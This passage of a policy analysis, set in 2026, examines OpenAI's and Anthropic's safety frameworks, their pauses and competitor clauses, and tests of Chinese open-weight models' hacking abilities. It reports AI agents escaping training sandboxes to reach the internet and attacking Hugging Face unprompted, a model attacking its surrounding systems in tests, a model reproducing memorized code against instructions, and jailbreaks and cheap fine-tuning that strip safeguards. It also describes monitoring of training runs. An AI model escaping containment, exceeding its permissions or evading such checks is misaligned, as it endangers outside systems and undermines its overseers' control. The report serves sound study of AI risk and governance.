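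OpenAI had not been monitoring that model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Meanwhile, tests of another model, Astra, showed a sharp rise in hacking ability. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

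| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's action | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Pauses Astra work that does not meet new security rules | Possible Critical hacking ability |
| 18 August | Discloses a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold | Hugging Face break-in and Astra's abilities |
| 28 August | Restarts a large training run | New security rules in place |
| 1 September | Rates Astra Critical and judges it safe enough to release soon | Stronger safeguards |
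| 20 September to 1 October | Pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent reached the internet |

The August slowdown may have been the first public case of a leading company delaying a model over its hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). It was not a complete halt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes smaller-scale work continuing under stricter controls after the two-week pause. The framework requires OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but the company gave Astra that rating only when it also declared the safeguards sufficient. A strict reader might say that development should have stopped entirely on 7 August. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet confirmed the rating and was adding safeguards as it worked.

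OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Programs inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful investigators. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false. OpenAI says the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing the work requires, so a rival that skips it could do the same work with about 17% less computing.

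OpenAI also strengthened its protection against misuse. In a test of attempts to get around safeguards on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At launch, OpenAI planned to restrict Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Another test checked whether a model would attack the surrounding systems when it was supposed to be solving a task. Sol tried to do so in 56% of cases and Astra in none, but OpenAI tested Sol without its production safeguards, so the 56% does not describe how it behaves in ordinary use.

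Despite Astra's good results, another escape occurred on 20 September, when an agent in training exploited a fault in its network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the work only after two and a half hours. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

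OpenAI described its revised rules on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. They divide a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. Frontier training now runs without internet access, and OpenAI can stop training or withhold a release if the evidence of safety is inadequate. A central system can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That limit would not have prevented most of the delay in September if the delay came from deciding whether to give the order.

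The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

OpenAI did not cite a Chinese model in any of its explanations for the pauses, and their timing fits the incidents and test results it did cite. It also does not seem to have been short of customers. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that in September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. Commercial pressure to cut safeguards may have come more from this shortage, which made the 20% spent on monitoring harder to spare, than from users leaving for free models.

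### What became of the clause

OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the competitor clause by December 2026. It would have had to announce this publicly, and its statements on Astra describe stronger safeguards but mention no adjustment for a rival. This does not rule out that the Safety Advisory Group quietly took other companies' weak safeguards into account when it judged Astra's sufficient.

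The clause of April 2025 probably still stands, because OpenAI does not seem to have published a replacement for the Preparedness Framework. The company promised in August to revise the framework, but still used it to approve Astra in September. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured evidence of safety before any frontier training run continues, and said the company was still working on a framework to set out these practices. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for models covered by European law, leaves the Preparedness Framework in use.

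The pauses are weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if the clause applied. Most of the new rules are meant to stop its own models from escaping or acting without permission, and that protection is just as useful when a rival is careless. The clause matters most for safeguards against misuse, which achieve less when people can get the same help elsewhere. The clause would face its first serious test if someone published an open-weight model with Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI could then argue that restricting Astra no longer prevented many attacks, and security teams would have a good reason to demand fuller access for defence.

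OpenAI has meanwhile begun to argue for common rules. Siddiqui reports that, at a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed pausing voluntarily alongside rival companies, though agreement might be difficult. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for companies to act together, with government backing, to keep safety in step with capability. A post of 30 November went further and proposed limits that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards work. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI argued a company that holds back alone can fall behind, and said its own pause had hurt its competitive position. OpenAI did not specify the first limit or what evidence would be enough to pass it.

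Such rules would address the problem behind the clause by raising the standards of careless developers, which would give careful ones less reason to lower theirs. But they would work only if they covered the Chinese developers. If only American companies agreed, a developer outside the agreement could still publish a dangerous model without safeguards, and OpenAI could still cite that release as a reason to relax its own safeguards.

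## Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause

OpenAI gave itself permission to relax its safeguards if a rival was careless, but does not appear to have done so. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it withdrew its 2023 promise to stop developing models that it could not make safe. It argued that a company that pauses alone lets less careful developers take the lead. Nine months later, it nevertheless delayed its next model.

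### What Anthropic promised from 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the first safety framework of its kind. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI.

The policy consisted of if-then rules. If a model reached a given level of dangerous ability, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place, which it called an AI Safety Level. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for example, is mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models", as quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

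The promise always had an exception based on what rivals did. At first it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another frontier developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including from its own models, and press the American government to regulate.

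Anthropic wrote this broader exception three months before DeepSeek released R1 and six months before OpenAI adopted its competitor clause. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had recommended such exceptions in 2023. The idea that a company may relax its safeguards if a competitor is less careful therefore predates strong Chinese open-weight models.

The if-then rules changed what Anthropic built. To meet ASL-3, it developed filters for weapons-related content, which it switched on in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk from its models was low. A well-resourced laboratory trial later did not show that the risk was high either.

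### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Promised if safeguards are inadequate | No general promise |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Company commitment | Company commitment |
| Protecting weights from theft by governments | Company commitment at higher capability levels | Recommendation to the whole industry |
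| Safety goals for the coming years | Broad standards for later levels | Detailed public roadmap, not binding |
| Overall assessment of risk | No regular report | Report every three to six months |

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what other developers do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. It recommends, for instance, that developers of very capable models make a "strong argument" that the models won't make anyone much more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using them or stealing them. The company says it will promote these recommendations but cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

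The roadmap includes unconventional computer security research and a central record of all important development work, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Anthropic (2026) reported on its policy page in April that it had launched the security projects and replaced its goal for them with more detailed ones.

Anthropic must explain in its risk reports why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. The reports also cover models that only its staff use, if these add significant risk. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high but goes ahead partly because its own marginal contribution is small, it must also compare its safeguards with its rivals', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to bring about regulation. If its small contribution is a major reason for going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit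 Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report. Anthropic's rules are more open on this point than OpenAI's, which allow OpenAI to weigh the risk from other companies' models without announcing that it has done so.

Outside experts must review a risk report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They see an almost complete version of the report and publish their findings. None of Anthropic's models required such a review in February, although the company was already trying out the process.

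Anthropic weakened its commitment to add stronger safeguards later, but Williams and Freund stress that it did not lower any safeguard already in use.

### The commitments related to competitors

Anthropic retained some promises to delay, but made them depend on what its rivals do. These promises are in Appendix A of the policy, "Commitments Related to Competitors".

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay if necessary? |
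|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, now or soon, can show that they have contained catastrophic risk | Protection at least as good as theirs | Yes, until it matches them |
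| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The appendix does not cover what is probably the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that case.

Anthropic's commitment to delay when it is in the lead resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. In that model, the leader's safety declines gradually as its lead shrinks, whereas Anthropic's duty to delay ends altogether once the company no longer believes its lead is significant.

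Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors applies only if all of them are careful, so a single careless developer can cancel it. A developer of open-weight models could easily be that developer, because it would struggle to show that it had contained the risk. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December 2026 that requires a committee to approve its more capable open-weight releases. A new written policy would not be strong evidence that DeepSeek had contained the risk. However, DeepSeek would count as a competitor under the commitment only if it had a highly capable model or would soon have one.

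The two companies also handle uncertainty about their rivals differently. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a rival is careless before it relaxes its safeguards, so the stricter rule stands when it does not know. Anthropic takes on its stricter duties only when it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, and it admits that it will often lack enough information, so those duties may never take effect.

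Much depends on what "highly capable" means. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used the term for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In version 3.1, it clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways to cross the threshold. Either models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research.

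Anthropic illustrates a doubling with a year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. At double speed, two such years fit into one, so the gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. This makes the threshold very high. Anthropic added in July that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. A model that keeps progress steady as other sources of improvement run out could therefore do much of the company's research without triggering the duty to delay, unless it could replace the whole research staff.

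The other revisions went in both directions:

- **Version 3.1 (2 April 2026):** Anthropic states that it remains free to pause in situations outside Appendix A and would "strongly consider" doing so. It calls this a clarification.
- **Version 3.2 (29 April):** The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review and must approve the reviewers.
- **Version 3.3 (26 May):** Anthropic redefines its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model now crosses it by replacing scarce experts, where before it had only to help a capable group significantly.
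- **Version 3.4 (8 July):** At least 200 employees see the complete risk reports. Previously all staff with regular clearance did.

### Which rivals Anthropic had in mind

Anthropic names no competitor in version 3.0. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) mentions neither China nor open weights. It gives three reasons for the change: tests cannot show clearly whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, the political climate has turned against regulation, and one company would struggle to meet the highest safety levels alone. To illustrate the last problem, it cites the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable governments "currently not possible".

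Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, attributes the change mainly to flaws in the old design. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post, he writes that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the required security ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years. Williams and Freund add that this gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Competition matters to this argument because a long pause would put Anthropic at a disadvantage, but the argument would still apply if every rival were American.

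In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If he is right, American rivals alone would usually prevent Anthropic from having a significant lead, so its commitment to delay while in the lead would rarely apply even if Chinese developers released nothing.

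China matters more to Anthropic's case against a complete halt. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". His concern is who has powerful AI, and a closed Chinese model would raise it as much as an open-weight one. In 2025, he similarly called R1's open weights mostly a red herring.

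Anthropic lowered a safety standard when it withdrew its promise to pause, and it openly cited its rivals as a reason. But the evidence points to pressure from American companies and from competition in general. Chinese open-weight releases were at most a small part of the cause.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics argue that people had relied on the promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Some said the company was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. Mowshowitz also quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who had rebuked a critic for questioning when the company would pause and insisted that the conditions were "very clear". Hubinger replies that he was describing what the conditions were and never said they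 could not change.

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and the exception for rivals was in the text. Karnofsky accepts that people could still easily think the promise was binding, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. Mowshowitz thinks the company benefited from it, because it made people more willing to work there or support the company. He compares it with an earlier belief, which Anthropic staff had encouraged, that the company would not advance the frontier of AI.

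Mowshowitz also objects to the new rule itself. Under the 2024 exception, Anthropic could relax only if a rival had passed a danger threshold or was about to. Now Anthropic can be the first to pass it. He expects other companies to become less willing to make sacrifices for safety once the best-known advocate of caution has accepted the logic of a race. Williams and Freund also worry that others will use the change as an excuse. OpenAI's rules became stricter later in 2026, so at least the largest rival does not seem to have followed Anthropic in loosening its rules.

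Karnofsky defends the withdrawal by arguing that a pause by one careful company would achieve little. Others would keep going, and the company that stopped would lose influence and the ability to study the most advanced models. He does not expect a pause to persuade governments either. He argues that for a long time a company will be unable to show either that its models are safe or that they are dangerous, so a pause would look like a false alarm. He leaves open that a lone pause could someday be the best way to raise the alarm, but does not want to promise one in advance.

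The commentators disagree less than their tone suggests. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, though he wants the company held accountable for making the promise. Mowshowitz prefers an open withdrawal to a quiet breach later. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, mainly because of the new reports and roadmap. They also argue that a company that blames a lack of collective action should be campaigning harder for regulation than Anthropic was.

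The argument against pausing alone is weakest for a leading company, because its pause might also slow developers who distil its models. Marginal-risk reasoning also does little to justify such a company's weaker protection against theft, since no rival has released an equally capable model. Karnofsky defends the weaker protection better by arguing that stronger protection was not achievable in the time available.

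### Amodei's case for slowing down

After February, Anthropic acted more cautiously than its policy required. In April 2026 it gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. Version 3.0 of the policy has no threshold for hacking, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had removed the earlier references to cyber operations. How much such a restriction achieves depends on how soon an open-weight model matches the restricted model's hacking abilities.

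In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry should slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He said similar but milder incidents had occurred at other companies, including Anthropic. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of more capable agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

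Amodei had seen little sense in earlier calls for a pause, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He thinks current models are good subjects for that research, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
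2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China, as far as they can verify compliance. The United States keeps its controls on chip exports in the meantime.

This plan fits the rewritten policy well. Anthropic acts alone where it would lose little ground to competitors, and asks for joint action on anything that would lose it the lead. The plan also answers the claim that slowing down would let China win. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei argues the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees, although he considers even Anthropic's best safety practices badly inadequate.

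Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a joint decision by AI companies to develop products more slowly could look like a cartel. Amodei acknowledged in his essay that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He also asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks. On 18 September, within about a week of the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

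The suit makes it difficult for a cautious company to slow down, because it loses ground if it acts alone and may break the law if it coordinates with others. If a court accepts that public statements can amount to an agreement, even published promises to match rivals' safeguards, like those in Appendix A, might carry some legal risk. A law that bound every developer would avoid the problem.

### The delayed training run

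On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first and largest stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

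A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only about 12% to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese developers. The delay would therefore expose Anthropic mainly to American competition.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already assigned dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. That is less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggested for a law, which suggests how much further he would go if rivals had to do the same.

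Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished training one group of models and would spend the time refining them, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose the delay if it were a sham. Pressure from critics may also have contributed to the delay. Earlier in November a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

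Nolan reports that the company's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that markets force companies to lower their safety standards.

Appendix A probably did not require the delay, since Anthropic's lead was small and not all its rivals could show that they had contained the risk. The company slowed down alone, though it had declined in February to promise that it would. Mowshowitz said in the spring that he would publicly admit he had been wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at a significant cost. Six weeks may be too short to meet that test, but a much longer delay after January, while rivals kept training, would be hard to dismiss.

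## Three Chinese releases of 2026: capability and safeguards measured

OpenAI and Anthropic let some of their duties depend on how capable and careful other developers are. Between July and October 2026, several government institutes, a security firm and Anthropic itself published measurements of the capabilities and safeguards of three Chinese models: Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Most of these tests concern hacking.

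### GLM-5.2 and the length of the gap

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has tested the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023, used it to measure the capability gap between open-weight and closed models. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* identifies the earlier closed model that performed about as well as the open one and counts the months between the two releases.

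The researchers tested the models on 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography, attacks on websites and working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight call for an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. They also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. In one range, The Last Ones, the attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

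On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI therefore puts the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025.

CAISI, the American testing body, reached a similar result for hacking. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) combines several benchmarks on one scale, on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher would have ten-to-one odds of solving it, or a 91% chance.

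| Open-weight model and test | Closed model at about the same level | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, UK AISI's short tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2, UK AISI's simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.2, CAISI's hacking benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2, all CAISI's benchmarks | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, UK AISI's short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, UK AISI's simulated network | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 |

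Z.ai had claimed a smaller gap, placing GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But the model did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had built itself. CAISI's result is better evidence because developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident.

UK AISI considers its simulated network result weaker evidence than its short-task result, because it has only a few such networks. GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11 of 32, and the researchers can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The network also has no defenders, and nothing happens if the model sets off an alarm. However, the researchers did not adjust their setup to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so they probably underestimated these models slightly. These findings don't extend to biology or other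 fields.

The measured gap also gives only the age of the closed model that an open one has caught up with, and does not predict how soon an open model will match the latest closed ones. This limitation was important in June because GLM-5.2 had matched neither Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview nor OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which two months earlier had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever recorded.

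The open-weight models were cheaper to use. One full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models elsewhere, so what it paid may have differed. For a criminal who wants to attack thousands of small targets, a lower price may matter more than having a model that is a few months ahead in capability.

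GLM-5.2's safeguards had mixed results. It refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of the ten tasks from CAISI that involved building an exploit (code that uses a flaw in a program to mount an attack). Security researchers build exploits too, so a model that refused all such work would be less useful to them. GLM-5.2 also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, though fewer than the other Chinese models. It did better at protecting its users, as none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it while it was working through a user's emails and documents.

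The tests differ from those on R1, which blocked none of Cisco's harmful prompts, but they suggest that the trained safeguards of Chinese open-weight models had improved since early 2025. CAISI notes that its results cover only how easily people can misuse the model without altering it.

### Kimi K3 and ExploitBench

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on its own service in mid-July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) released a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only a small selection of tests, and they called their results preliminary.

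Their main test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 real flaws, all from after 2023, in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code on websites. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. Researchers check for up to 16 achievements. The easiest include reaching the faulty code and making it crash. Harder ones include reading and writing the program's memory at will and controlling which instructions it runs next. The hardest is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. A model's score is the percentage of available achievements it reaches across all 41 flaws.

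A model can therefore earn a fair score without building an exploit that takes over a computer. The benchmark also does not test whether a model can find unknown flaws, because the patch shows where the flaw is. The skill it measures is still useful to criminals, since many people take weeks or months to install a patch after its release.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models (average) |
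|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws with arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Step reached on the simulated network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

*Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, published by The Decoder, gives the exact scores. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% two weeks earlier, so differences of a few points between reports mean little, but Kimi K3's deficit of 44 points is far larger. Kimi K3 alarmed politicians in Washington, but at building exploits it was closer to GLM-5.2 than to the leading American models.

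Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models did so six or seven times. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker making 22 attempts would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten attempts are too few to establish that rate, and on a real network the failures might alert someone. Still, UK AISI and CAISI conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once someone gives it access.

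The two institutes tested the American models with their outside filters turned off to measure the models' full abilities, but ordinary customers get the versions with filters. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. For someone with no special access, Kimi K3 may therefore have been more helpful for hacking, even though it was the weaker model.

The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 was so much better on general benchmarks than at hacking. Donald Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of training the model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about hacking, so a collection of Claude's answers would include little on the subject. If so, safeguards on a closed model delay the spread of dangerous abilities to other models as well as stopping its own users, a benefit that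 marginal-risk arguments tend to leave out. The explanation is speculative, though, and assumes that the accusation is true.

### GLM-5.3 and the testers' interests

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and delayed releasing the weights by two weeks for safety work. The model uses the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai attributes all the improvement to further trial-and-reward training in artificial environments, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had the model practise hacking tasks. Filters on American models cannot prevent this, because a developer that trains a skill directly does not need to copy it from those models.

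Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5. Z.ai has an interest in reporting a high score, but outside testers also found a large improvement. CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking in an assessment published on 17 September. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which does not compete with Z.ai, found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

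The most alarming results come from Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 is good at building complete exploits without human help, the same ability that led Anthropic to restrict access to Mythos Preview. A similarly capable open-weight model thus appeared about five months later, within UK AISI's range of four to seven months.

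Anthropic's researchers also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the method. The same methods all failed on Claude models with their usual safeguards. Anthropic sells Claude partly on its safety, so it gains from both findings. Other testers' results support the GLM-5.3 finding, but the comparison with Claude comes only from Anthropic. It covers only simple methods, so a determined attacker might do better against Claude.

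The design of Z.ai's protections helps explain the result. According to Baptista and Chen, the company said it had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training carries over to downloaded copies, and it is cheap to remove. In a report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China put the cost of removing it at a few thousand dollars in computing. Both committees want to reduce American companies' use of Chinese models, but their figure is consistent with earlier research on fine-tuning.

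The security firm Irregular, which does not develop a rival model, tested the published version of GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another, and recover from mistakes. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that it refused none of the attacks and completed three at least once. In the successful attacks, it moved between machines, wrote and repaired its own tools, and extracted the target data.

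This was the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, but AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models. Irregular first saw this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. Open-weight models may therefore be further behind on long attacks than on single exploits. UK AISI's results for GLM-5.2 showed the same pattern.

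In a separate exercise, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Reviewers found that in roughly 80% of the successful runs, the model had used code memorized in training, which made the changes easier to spot. It repeatedly reproduced memorized code even when Irregular prohibited this. Closed models also rely on memory in such tests. Scores on well-known open-source software may therefore overstate how well any model would do on private code, including a bank's.

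GLM-5.3 meets the first condition for a race to the bottom more clearly than R1 did. R1 was easy to misuse but could do little damage. GLM-5.3 was about as good at building exploits as a model that its American developer had considered too dangerous for general release, and GLM-5.3 had much weaker safeguards.

### The bank breaches in South Korea

Attackers broke into several South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October 2026, a few weeks after Z.ai's two-week delay was due to end. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reports that the breaches exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions. She calls them the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. President Lee Jae Myung said AI now makes hacking easy even for people without specialised skills.

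Shinhan Bank said the breach affected about 25,000 of its customers, while KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 and Hana Bank 89 (Lee, 2026, *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*). The records stolen from Shinhan included names, phone numbers, annual incomes and loan limits. This information is useful for fraud, but the breaches were much less serious than an attack that emptied accounts or stopped payments would have been.

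*Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the American security company CrowdStrike traced the attacks to someone who may speak Chinese and seemed to be after money. The attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese tool that automatically tests networks for weaknesses, together with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. They also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, a model from the American company xAI, in separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Police had not identified the attacker and did not know whether one person or a group was responsible.

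It is hard to tell from this how much GLM-5.3 contributed. The attacker combined it with another Chinese model, a specialised hacking tool and American products, and might have succeeded without it. ARTEX may have mattered more than any of the models. In an interview with Hall shortly before the breaches, the Cambridge researcher Hanna Foerster said that much of the danger comes from the software around a model, which lets it run code and act on its own. The use of Grok suggests that keeping a model closed does not by itself keep it from criminals, although its developer can close their accounts.

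The House committees nevertheless present South Korea as an early warning, and the case supports them in one respect, because a criminal was willing to use Chinese models against banks almost as soon as the models were available. South Korea's financial authorities responded by considering looser rules on separating banks' internal networks from outside ones, so that banks could use AI for defence. These are bank security rules rather than AI safety standards, but the response shows that attacks with AI can also lead officials to consider relaxing protections.

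### How serious the harm has been

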